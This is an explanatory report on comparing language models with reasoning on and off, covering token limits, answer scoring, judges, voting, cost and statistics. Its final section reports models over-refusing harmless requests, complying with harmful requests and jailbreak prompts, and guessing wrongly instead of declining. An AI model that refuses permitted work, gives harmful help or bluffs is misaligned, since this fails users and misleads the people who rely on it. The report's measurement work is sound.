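In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured how the length of a correct reply grows with problem size. They tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The four tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. For each task, they generated 100 problems of each size, with sizes ranging from 2 to 500 elements.

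The average length *L* of correct replies followed a power law in the problem size *n*:

*L*(*n*) = *A* (*n*/*ñ*)^α.

Here *ñ* is a reference size, about 118 for these problems, *A* is the average length at that size, and α sets how quickly length grows. The fitted values of α ranged from 0.41 to 0.89, so doubling the size of a problem multiplied the length of a correct reply by 1.3 to 1.9. On the list-position task at the recommended temperature, the factor was about 1.43 to 1.48.

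For the 14-billion-parameter model on addition, *A* was about 11,600 tokens and α about 0.74, so the formula gives an average correct reply of roughly 6,200 tokens for 50 numbers, 10,300 for 100, 17,200 for 200 and 28,700 for 400. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, most correct replies would probably fit at 50 numbers, but the average one would be too long at 200. Some replies would exceed the limit with fewer than 200 numbers, because reply lengths vary.

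A direct answer to the same problems is a number, which takes only a few tokens whether the list has 50 entries or 400. The limit therefore barely affects the direct mode but restricts the thinking mode more as the problems grow. The larger problems are often the ones where thinking would otherwise have the biggest advantage.

The models also became less accurate on larger problems, and a tight token limit makes that decline look steeper than it is. From the final scores alone, a reader cannot tell whether a model lost track of the sum or needed another 5,000 tokens. Laber and colleagues stopped replies at 75,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. They left the unfinished replies out of the length averages, so the averages for the largest problems are, if anything, too low.

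These results come from one family of older models and four artificial tasks, and the pattern does not always hold. On the binary addition problems, GPT-5's replies ran out of tokens most often at intermediate sizes, not at the largest. GPT-5 may not have worked through the longest additions in full. When a model does not work through the whole problem, greater difficulty does not necessarily lead to more truncated replies.

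### Prompts that ask for steps

The same prompt can affect the two modes differently. An instruction to work step by step adds visible reasoning to the reply when thinking is off. With thinking on, the model may already have reasoned through the problem in its trace, so the instruction mainly makes the visible answer longer.

Suppose a model gets 30% of a set of problems right when it writes only the answer, 60% when it shows its steps, and 75% with thinking on. Thinking adds 45 percentage points over writing only the answer, but only 15 over showing steps. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines, and either baseline could be labeled "thinking off".

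A prompt can lead a model to reason in its written answer even without the words "step by step". For HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 exam questions, Artificial Analysis uses the test's official prompt, which asks every model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. If a model with thinking off writes the explanation first, it can work out the answer there. This probably narrows the gap between the modes compared with a prompt that asks only for the answer.

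Asking a Claude model to think carefully also makes it more likely to produce a hidden reasoning trace, and Anthropic warns that small differences in phrasing can matter. A tester who adds this request to both conditions may lengthen the visible working in direct-answer mode and the hidden trace in reasoning mode. Old prompts can have a similar effect if they tell the model to double-check its work. Anthropic advises removing such instructions from prompts for Opus 5, because the model already checks its work and they make it check too much.

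### Finding the answer in the reply

Before a program can score a reply, it has to find the final answer in the text. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's replies to GSM8K and scored them with three rules.

| Rule for finding the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the last number in the reply | 90.37% |
| Take the number after a fixed marker | 87.87% |
| Look for phrases such as "answer is", or an equals sign | 54.59% |

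The replies were identical, so the 36-point range comes entirely from the scoring. The loosest rule often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

This can favour one mode when the visible answer contains leaked working, as it did in nearly half of Kimi-K2.6's direct answers on a test of image questions. For example, the sales chart from the first section has bars at 340 and 391. With thinking off, a model might write that the bars are 340 and 381 and the answer is 12%, then correct the misreading and write that the answer is 15%. A program that takes the first match records 12% and marks the reply wrong. With thinking on, the same false start would stay in the trace, and the visible answer would contain only the 15%. The rule would therefore lower only the direct score.

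Taking the last number avoids this mistake but causes others. If the reply is "Sales grew by 15%, from 340 units to 391", the program records 391 instead of 15%. This can happen in either mode but is more likely in wordy answers.

The software must also separate the trace from the answer correctly. Laber and colleagues scored only the text after the marker that ends the trace, and counted the reply as wrong if the marker was missing. Without that step, a program may score a number from the trace as the answer. Switching thinking off can also cause formatting errors. Anthropic says Opus 5 then occasionally writes internal tags or a tool call as ordinary text. A scoring program may not recognise the answer among the tags, and a tool call written as text will not run.

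Some multiple-choice tests are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives the answer letters at a single position, without using a written reply. Verma found that this worked badly when the position did not match the chat format. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, one model scored 77.20% when it wrote out its answers but 21.10%, slightly worse than guessing, when the program read the letter probabilities at the first position of a chat reply. With thinking on, the first token normally belongs to the reasoning trace, so this method cannot give a meaningful score for that mode.

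### The judge's own mode

When a question has no exact answer, another model often grades the reply, and that judge can also run with thinking on or off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges on RewardBench, a collection of paired replies in which one is known to be better. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with thinking off and then on. Guessing would give 50%.

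| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Thinking helped in every case, but by very different amounts. It raised the 4B judge's average by about 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation. Giving the same judge seven solved examples instead of having it think raised the average by 4.5 points and took more than eight times the computation. The smallest judge stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with thinking on, so thinking does not make an inadequate judge reliable.

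Safety was also the main exception for the larger judges. With thinking off, a written list of criteria raised the 4B judge's safety score from 84.2% to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% with thinking on and no list. The researchers explain that judging safety means applying a specific policy, which the list states. The smallest judge's safety score fell to 44.0% with the list.

Thinking also made the 4B judge more consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two replies, it kept its verdict 91.3% of the time with thinking on and 83.4% with thinking off. When they had another model pad the worse reply, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%. There were small exceptions. In both chat categories, for example, naming a reply's supposed author swayed the judge slightly more with thinking on.

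Jayarao and colleagues ran each mode at Qwen's recommended temperature, so their study has a mild form of the problem described above. The difference between 0.6 and 0.7 is unlikely to explain gains of 20 points. The results are less certain to apply to today's much larger judges, which have less room to improve.

A judge's mistakes can shrink the measured effect of thinking, even when the same judge grades both modes. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly with thinking off and 80% with thinking on, and a judge marks each reply as right or wrong. If 20% of the judge's verdicts are wrong at random, the measured scores will be 62% and 68%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. If 5% are wrong, the scores will be 68% and 77%, a gap of 9 points.

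Systematic errors can distort the comparison more than random ones. Leaked working makes direct answers longer, and a judge with thinking off is more biased towards longer answers, so it might favour them. None of these studies tested that combination directly. Using a different judge for each mode would be worse, because the measured gap between the modes would include the difference between the judges.

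Artificial Analysis divides the pass-or-fail checks for the professional tasks in one of its main benchmarks among Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort, GPT-5.5 at high and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high. The same judge always grades a given check, so every tested model is held to the same standard. Judges can differ between benchmarks, however. GPT-4.1, a direct-answer model, grades HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, while GPT-5.4 at low effort grades HealthBench Professional. If a model scores differently on these two tests, the judge and its mode may account for part of the difference.

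## What would a fair comparison look like?

Even with correct labels and a reliable scorer, a tester still has to decide what to compare. The tester may want to know how turning thinking on or off affects one model, how training a model to reason affects it, or which product to use. Each question needs its own pair of runs, and a result that answers one question can be misleading about another.

### Matching the design to the question

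A tester can measure the effect of the switch by running one hybrid model in both modes on the same questions and changing nothing else. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table shows average accuracy and tokens per answer for four of them.

| Model | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Tokens, thinking off |
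|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9% | 8,900 | 72.3% | 2,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4% | 3,200 | 63.7% | 1,700 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5% | 13,500 | 27.0% | 915 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9% | 16,400 | 42.4% | 5,500 |

Because the weights are the same, any reliable difference between the runs comes from turning thinking on or off. But the model is trained to answer in both modes, and its direct answers may still include reasoning. With thinking off, Kimi-K2.5 loses only 1.6 points, perhaps because it still writes 2,400 tokens, enough for a lot of visible working, while Seed-OSS writes 915 tokens and loses 24.5 points.

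Averages over several benchmarks can also hide opposite effects. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 70.0% and lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 35.9% to 21.6%. Readers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the model reasoned poorly on the programming problems or reached its output limit before finishing.

Measuring what reasoning training contributed requires two models, one with the training and one without, that are otherwise as alike as possible. Running one hybrid in both modes cannot measure this, because both modes come from a model that had the training. The cleanest way to get such a pair is controlled training, as in the study above that trained small models on one teacher's direct or reasoned answers. This is expensive, so researchers mostly do it with small models, and the results may not carry over to large commercial ones.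 Sibling models are a cheaper substitute, but they usually also differ in their training data.

Someone choosing a product should compare complete systems, each at its recommended settings. The result shows what a customer would get but does not isolate the effect of thinking.

### Equal limits are not equal tokens

The modes also use very different amounts of computation. A tester can give both the same number of tokens, spend the same amount of money on each, or let both run without a limit, and this choice can change which mode performs better.

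The simplest way to equalise tokens is to set the same output limit for both modes, but this restricts only the mode that needs more tokens. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens. The model got 93.1% of problems right when answering directly, using 152 tokens on average, compared with 56.9% and 460 tokens when thinking.

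Most of the loss came from truncation, which the researchers separate from the quality of the reasoning with a simple formula:

accuracy with thinking = *F* × *a* + (1 − *F*) × *t*.

Here *F* is the share of replies that finish within the limit, *a* is the accuracy of those replies, and *t* is the accuracy of the truncated ones. In this run 37.4% of replies finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. The scorer found a correct answer in 31.8% of the rest. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%.

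It also gives a rough estimate of the share of replies that must finish for thinking mode to match direct mode. If *a* and *t* stayed the same, *F* would have to reach (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or about 91%. In practice, thinking mode matched direct mode at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens per answer and direct mode used 153.

The longer a model's traces are, the higher the token limit it needs. Even at 4,096 tokens, the larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.5% with thinking and 98.0% without. A shared limit that is high enough for one model can therefore be too low for another, even on problems that are easy for both.

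A tester can equalise the tokens actually used by shortening the thinking. *HyperThink* (2026) compares a method for more efficient reasoning with three ways of running the same base model: thinking without a limit, thinking held to about as many tokens as the new method uses, and direct answers. A study of the switch could run the model in the same three ways, but set the thinking budget to the length of the direct answers. Comparing unlimited with shortened thinking would show how much the budget reduces performance, and comparing shortened thinking with direct answers would show which mode performs better with few tokens.

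Shortening the thinking makes the comparison fair only at small token budgets. At larger budgets, the direct mode needs a way to use the extra tokens. Raising its limit does little, because the model stops when it has finished. When Nie and colleagues raised the direct limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens on the harder MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 68.6%.

### Many direct answers against one long trace

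Majority voting is one way to use the extra tokens. The model answers the same question several times, and the software submits the most common final answer. If a thinking answer takes 5,000 tokens and a direct answer takes 500, ten direct answers use about as many tokens as one thinking answer.

Voting helps when the correct answer is already the most common one. With two possible answers and five independent votes, the majority is right 68% of the time if each vote has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. On open-ended questions, wrong answers often differ from one another, so a correct answer can win with less than half the votes. Voting also needs some randomness, since five identical replies are no better than one, and final answers that a program can match. It works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but has no simple equivalent for essays.

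*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) was an early comparison of reasoning models' performance with and without thinking. The main model tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had no setting to turn thinking off, so the researchers began its reply with a pre-written thinking block stating that the thinking was finished. On problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, with a limit of about 700 tokens in both modes, the model scored 51.3% when answering directly and 28.9% when thinking.

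Direct answers generally did better with budgets below about 3,000 tokens. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking did better on single attempts, but direct answers did better when a problem counted as solved if any of two or more attempts was right. In programming, however, thinking did better on single attempts even with small budgets.

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt is correct is reasonable when something can identify the correct attempt. In formal mathematics, the proof checker Lean can do this, and several direct attempts matched the accuracy of thinking with a quarter of the tokens. Without a checker, much of the apparent gain disappears. On AIME 2025, at least one direct attempt was right on 53.7% of the problems, but majority voting over direct attempts scored only 33.3%. Voting over thinking answers with the same budget per answer scored 30.0%, a difference of one problem on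 the 30-problem test.

Nie and colleagues retested the claim on newer models. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, all measured on the same type of hardware.

| Method | Limit per answer | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 4,096 | 684 | 68.6% |
| Five direct answers, majority vote | 512 | 1,970 | 57.0% |
| Five direct answers, majority vote | 1,024 | 2,685 | 76.6% |
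| One thinking answer | 2,048 | 1,706 | 54.8% |
| One thinking answer | 4,096 | 2,567 | 71.0% |

At about 2,600 tokens per question, a vote among five direct answers was 5.6 percentage points more accurate than a single thinking answer. But the token limit was still too low for thinking mode. In a related run at the same limit, the model used thinking only on the 284 problems it had not finished answering directly within 512 tokens, and 55% of those thinking traces did not finish. When the model wrote a separate answer from each unfinished trace, accuracy over all 500 problems reached 78.8% at 2,645 tokens per question, slightly above the vote.

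With a larger token budget, thinking would probably score higher. In the leakage tests described earlier, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8% on MATH-500 with thinking on, using an average of 4,384 tokens. That is enough for about eight direct answers, and three more votes are unlikely to add 16 points. The two studies may differ in prompts and sampling settings, so this comparison is rough. Still, the newer evidence supports the 2025 claim for tight budgets and gives little reason to extend it to larger ones.

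Voting does not replace reasoning training either. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary direct-answer model, up to 256 attempts per question. It did not reach the accuracy of a version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, although it was competitive at very small budgets. This is compatible with the results for hybrid models, because the direct answers that did well for Ma and Nie came from models that had already learned to reason at length, and Llama had not.

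Voting is a poor fit for long calculations because there are few correct answers to choose from if almost every attempt goes wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written steps, could not do even four additions in one turn, while R1 did more than 100. With Gemma 3 models, voting over direct answers did worse than written working that used the same number of tokens.

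A comparison at equal tokens should also let the thinking mode spend its budget well, which may mean several shorter traces. Studies disagree about the best arrangement:

- Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, found that voting and self-reflection used computation better than a larger thinking budget.
- *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that, with 16,000 tokens, several parallel traces were about 22% more accurate than one trace that the software kept extending.
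- Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found that a series of attempts, each building on the last, beat parallel voting in 95.6% of the configurations they tried.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because studies mean different things by longer thinking, such as forcing a model to continue after it has finished or giving it an earlier attempt to improve. So even if a vote among ten direct answers beats one very long reasoning trace, that doesn't show that direct answers are the best use of the tokens.

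### Equal cost

A hybrid model's output tokens normally cost the same in both modes, so comparing the modes at equal tokens is nearly the same as comparing them at equal cost. Voting adds some cost because the model has to read the question again for each attempt. When comparing different models, the one that uses fewer tokens can cost more.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, compared five inexpensive reasoning models with Claude Opus 5.5 and measured the cost of every call in dollars. GLM-5's output tokens cost $3.20 per million and Opus's cost $20, but one attempt at a mathematics problem cost 17.5 cents with GLM-5 and 10.3 cents with Opus. At those prices, GLM-5 must have written roughly ten times as many tokens. It solved 65% of the problems, while Opus solved 95%.

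The researchers also limited total output to two or four times the allowance for one answer, but spending still differed between methods under the same limit. On mathematics with the fourfold limit, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 17.6 cents per problem when it wrote three answers and then judged them, and 9.6 cents when it criticised and revised one answer. Reports therefore need to state the amount spent as well as the amount allowed.

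The rule for choosing among several answers is part of the method and can decide the result. On programming tasks, one method wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the public test examples. It gained 31 correct results across the five models compared with a single attempt, and lost none. Another method wrote three programs and had the model choose one, which gained 18 and lost 61. Many of these losses came from judging calls that returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases would have turned a loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6 without any extra model calls.

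Comparing costs also helps someone choose between a cheap model with extra computation and a stronger model that answers once. On programming, one attempt by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 tasks at 1.3 cents each, while Opus solved 93 at 2.8 cents. On mathematics, three Flash attempts and a judge reached 86.7% for 17.6 cents, while Opus was both more accurate and cheaper. But those are DeepSeek's peak prices, and which model is cheaper can depend on the time of day. At the off-peak rate, which is about half, Flash would cost about 9 cents on mathematics, slightly less than Opus, though it would still solve fewer problems.

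### No limit on either mode

Letting both modes finish their replies shows what each can do when cost does not matter. Every model has a maximum output length, so in practice this means setting limits high enough that almost no replies reach them.

Capping thinking tokens can greatly reduce the measured benefit of thinking. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of model-driven players on a shared task that requires taking the right actions on a bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 thinking tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Thinking therefore raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points with the cap and 39 without it.

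The reasons for failure also changed, which the success rate alone would not have shown. In the capped setting, episodes that ran out of time fell from 75 to 41, but episodes that ended in a wrong action rose from 97 to 109. A little thinking helped more teams act in time without making their actions more accurate.

A comparison that sets no limit on token use should report token counts beside the scores, so that readers can judge whether the gain is worth the expense. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 71 on the Artificial Analysis index and used 160 million tokens to run the tests. Without reasoning, it scored 55 and used 7.4 million, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*. Reasoning therefore added 16 points and used about 22 times as many tokens. At the $3 per million output tokens that Artificial Analysis gave at the time,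 the output cost about $480 with reasoning and $22 without.

These figures are for the two settings as a customer might use them. They do not show what the direct mode could have done with another 153 million tokens. Some of the tests involved long series of actions with tools, where majority voting has no simple equivalent.

### A paired comparison on 500 questions

When both modes answer the same questions, a tester can compare them question by question. Suppose 500 questions give these results:

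| | Direct right | Direct wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking right** | 300 | 90 |
| **Thinking wrong** | 30 | 80 |

Thinking mode is right on 390 questions (78%) and direct mode on 330 (66%), a difference of 12 percentage points. This difference comes entirely from the 120 questions on which the modes disagree, since the other 380 affect both scores equally.

We can find the uncertainty by scoring each question +1 if only thinking mode is right, −1 if only direct mode is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is 60/500 = 0.12, and the variance is 120/500 − 0.12² = 0.2256. The standard error is √(0.2256/500) = 0.0212. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 7.8 to 16.2 percentage points.

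A tester who knows only the two totals has to treat the runs as if they used unrelated questions. The standard error is then

√(0.78 × 0.22/500 + 0.66 × 0.34/500) = 0.0281,

which gives an interval of about 5.5 points either way. The paired interval is narrower because some questions are easy for both modes and some are hard for both, and comparing question by question removes that shared variation. Getting the same precision without pairing would take about 880 questions per mode. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a free reduction in uncertainty and recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions.

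Here both intervals exclude zero, so pairing changes only the precision. With a smaller effect, it can also change the conclusion. If thinking mode alone is right on 50 questions, direct mode alone on 30, both on 340 and neither on 80, thinking mode scores 4 percentage points higher. The paired interval runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. The unpaired interval runs from about −1.3 to 9.3, which includes zero and so leaves open whether thinking helped.

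Suppose thinking uses 8,000 tokens per answer and direct mode uses 500. Thinking then uses 4 million tokens to get 390 correct answers, or about 10,300 tokens per correct answer. Direct mode uses 250,000 tokens to get 330, or about 760 per correct answer. By this measure, direct mode is more than 13 times as efficient.

But tokens per correct answer can make a weak system look good, because easy questions take few tokens. In the results from Ning and colleagues, Seed-OSS used about 3,400 tokens per correct answer with thinking off and 26,200 with it on, but with thinking off it solved only about half as many problems. A buyer who already has direct mode needs to know how many tokens each additional correct answer takes. In the example, thinking adds 60 correct answers for 3.75 million tokens, or 62,500 each, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a correct answer.

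### Repeating the runs

The table of 500 questions comes from one run in each mode. A second run would move some questions between cells by chance. The 30 questions that the model got right only in direct mode may include some that it usually gets right with thinking.

Comparing a mode with itself is a useful check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, comparing two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. If two direct runs on the 500 questions each got 25 right that the other got wrong, then finding 30 questions that only direct mode gets right would be weak evidence that thinking harms any particular answer.

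Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. Let *V* be the variance across questions in the model's chance of being right, *W* the average variance of a single answer to a given question, and *K* the number of runs. For a test with *n* questions, the variance of the overall score is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

More runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Two runs cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

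Repeated runs can help more in a paired comparison, because pairing already removes much of the variation between questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example based on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Pairing alone leaves a standard error of about 4 points, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2.

A tester who collects five answers to each of 100 questions should average the answers to each question before calculating the uncertainty, because the 500 results are not independent. The calculation should also account for groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. Miller found that doing this for DROP, a reading test, made the standard error three times as large. According to a 2026 paper by Messing, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

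Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeated runs. It makes the answers look stable, but it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. In one of Miller's examples with true-or-false questions, it triples the variance between questions.

### Plotting score against cost

One score for each mode leaves out most of the settings a user can choose. Evaluators can compare the modes more fairly by testing several effort levels, budgets or numbers of votes and plotting the score against the tokens or money each setting used. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, the model's score on the index rose from 51 at low effort to 53 at medium and 56 at high.

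Such a plot lets a user rule out any setting that scores lower than another and uses at least as many tokens. In the MATH-500 results above, a single direct answer with 684 tokens beat a thinking answer with 1,706, but a thinking answer with 2,567 tokens beat both. When the lines for two modes cross like this, the better mode depends on the token budget.

The plot should include mixed approaches if users can choose them. Ning and colleagues also tried a prompt that told each model to match its effort to the question. With this prompt, Kimi-K2.5 scored 80.8% using 7,400 tokens per answer, a higher score with fewer tokens than when thinking was always on. For anyone willing to use that many tokens, the prompt was also a better choice in that test than keeping thinking always off.

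To find out whether more thinking helps, the tester has to change the thinking setting and run the same questions again. Sorting the answers from one run by length does not give the same information. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that unusually long answers can be a sign that a model is struggling, so short answers may look better even if more thinking would help on every question.

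### What a report must state

Readers need enough detail to identify both runs and repeat them, including the date, because tests change. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 71 on Artificial Analysis' index in December 2025 and 39 on version 4.1.1. By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Reasoning)* page listed an estimated 26, and its *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Non-reasoning)* page listed 18. The gap between the modes had shrunk from 16 points to 8 on a different set of tests, with no sign that the model had changed.

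A report should state:

- the exact model and version, and the company that hosted it
- the mode, and whether the model could skip thinking
- the effort level or thinking budget
- the output limit, and whether it covers the trace as well as the answer
- the temperature and other sampling settings, with the number of runs per question
- the tools available to the model
- the share of truncated replies in each mode, and how the scorer treated them
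- the average number of tokens per question, including thinking tokens and any extra votes or judging calls
- the date of the test and the version of the benchmark

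## Does thinking change the results of safety and honesty tests?

Yes, but the direction of the change varies. Turning thinking on can make the same model more likely to help with one kind of harmful request and less likely to help with another. It can also change how often the model answers "I don't know". A safety result therefore holds only for the mode the tester used.

In direct mode, the model has to start refusing or complying as soon as it starts writing. With thinking on, the answer also depends on the trace, where the model may recognise that an innocent-looking request is harmful, or may start working out the harmful content. Developers also train the two modes on different examples, which may include many more refusals for one mode than for the other.

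### Harmful requests in both modes

*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, tested about 30 models and settings on new or recently published questions, which most of the models were unlikely to have seen in training. On some of these questions, thinking had a large and predictable effect. For example, GPT-5 solved 8.1% of 31 recent newspaper word puzzles at minimal reasoning effort and 94.4% at high effort.

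The safety results were less consistent. The team used 120 plainly harmful requests and 96 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals. The table shows how often four hybrid models gave harmful help, as a percentage, so lower is safer.

| Model | Harmful requests: off | Harmful requests: on | Jailbreaks: off | Jailbreaks: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
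| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3 | 32.5 | 75.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 12.5 | 30.0 | 56.2 | 63.5 |

With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on plain requests and much better on jailbreaks, so whether thinking appears to make it safer depends on which requests are tested. Perhaps the reasoning trace helps the model recognize a disguised request, while a plain one is easy to refuse without it. Qwen3 did worse on both with thinking on. Claude's improvement on plain requests was two out of 120, which could be chance.

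DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces showed awareness of possible controversy on every harmful request, but the model did not reliably refuse, and 31.9% of its answers contained enough detail to be potentially harmful.

The team warns that open-weight reasoning models may be more vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 fit that pattern, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored at most 2.5% on harmful requests and zero on jailbreaks. Grok 3 mini, which is not open-weight, had the worst scores, 50.0% and 76.0%. The developer's safety training probably matters more than whether the weights are public.

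Thinking can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and extended thinking raised the rate. Such refusals are still rare, but a developer who turns on Opus 4.5's optional thinking should measure them again.

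A test also has to match the other conditions users get, such as the system prompt. In its 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. App users cannot turn off thinking on Opus 5, so an API test with thinking off and no system prompt would leave out both the thinking and the safety instructions they get.

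### Reasoning training can weaken refusals

Training a model to reason can itself change the model's behaviour, separately from the choice of mode. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the direct-answer models they started from. The four reasoning models in the table learned to reason by imitating larger models. The researchers also forced each reasoning model to skip its trace by closing the thinking block at once.

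Each cell lists percentages for the original direct-answer model, the reasoning model, and the reasoning model with its trace skipped, in that order. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

| Reasoning model | Harmful requests refused | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2 → 37.3 → 79.8 | 54.4 → 39.0 → 16.0 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0 → 46.0 → 88.5 | 67.1 → 58.1 → 44.4 |
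| s1.1-32B | 95.0 → 49.4 → 64.8 | 67.1 → 43.8 → 48.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6 → 89.2 → 99.2 | 70.5 → 71.6 → 41.2 |

The three models built from Qwen lost about half or more of their refusals after reasoning training. Skipping the reasoning trace restored most of the lost refusals in the two OpenThinker models, so the training had not erased their ability to refuse. But skipping the trace usually made the models much less accurate. These models had no trained direct-answer mode, so a hybrid model with one might lose less accuracy.

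Reasoning training also damaged some ordinary abilities. On the instruction-following test IFEval, s1.1-32B scored 37.3%, compared with 77.3% for the model it was trained from. It wrote about 3,300 tokens per reply instead of 350.

R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused 28.3% of jailbreak prompts with its normal reasoning trace and 89.1% without it. The original Llama model refused 19.5%. These tests contained only harmful prompts, so part of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

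Zhao and colleagues argue for adaptive reasoning, which means matching the amount of thinking to the task. When they cut traces short at different points, the best length varied between tests, and the full trace was usually not the best. They also had GPT-4o summarise each trace and let the reasoning model answer from the summary. This raised s1.1-32B's MMLU-Pro score from 43.8% to 69.6% and its IFEval score from 37.3% to 54.2%. Some of that gain may come from GPT-4o, since a stronger model can tidy up an argument or drop a mistake while summarising.

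Summaries did not always help. With them, OpenThinker-32B's score on LiveBench, a mixed set of language and data tasks, fell from 45.5% to 28.2%. Summaries also restored fewer refusals than skipping the trace did, and s1.1-32B still refused only 54.0% of harmful requests.

### Admitting ignorance

A model that doesn't know a fact can say so or guess. The FlagEval team asked 39 questions about obscure facts, four times each, and counted how often the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer.

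| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 71.8% | 20.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 68.6% | 16.7% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 58.3% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 63.5% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 59.6% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, low | 60.3% | 7.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 64.1% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
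| GPT-5 mini, high | 64.7% | 26.3% | 9.0% |

Claude declined to answer about twice as often with thinking on, while Gemini stopped declining altogether. On the questions Claude declined only with thinking on, it usually began its trace by noting that it might need to look the fact up.

Raising GPT-5 mini's effort level from low to high increased its share of correct answers by 4.4 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 19.2 points. More thinking may have led the model to plausible guesses on questions it would otherwise have declined to answer. A test of accuracy alone would favour high effort, but someone who relies on the answers without checking them might prefer low effort.

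The same trade-off appears between newer models. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

### Impossible statistics persuade both modes

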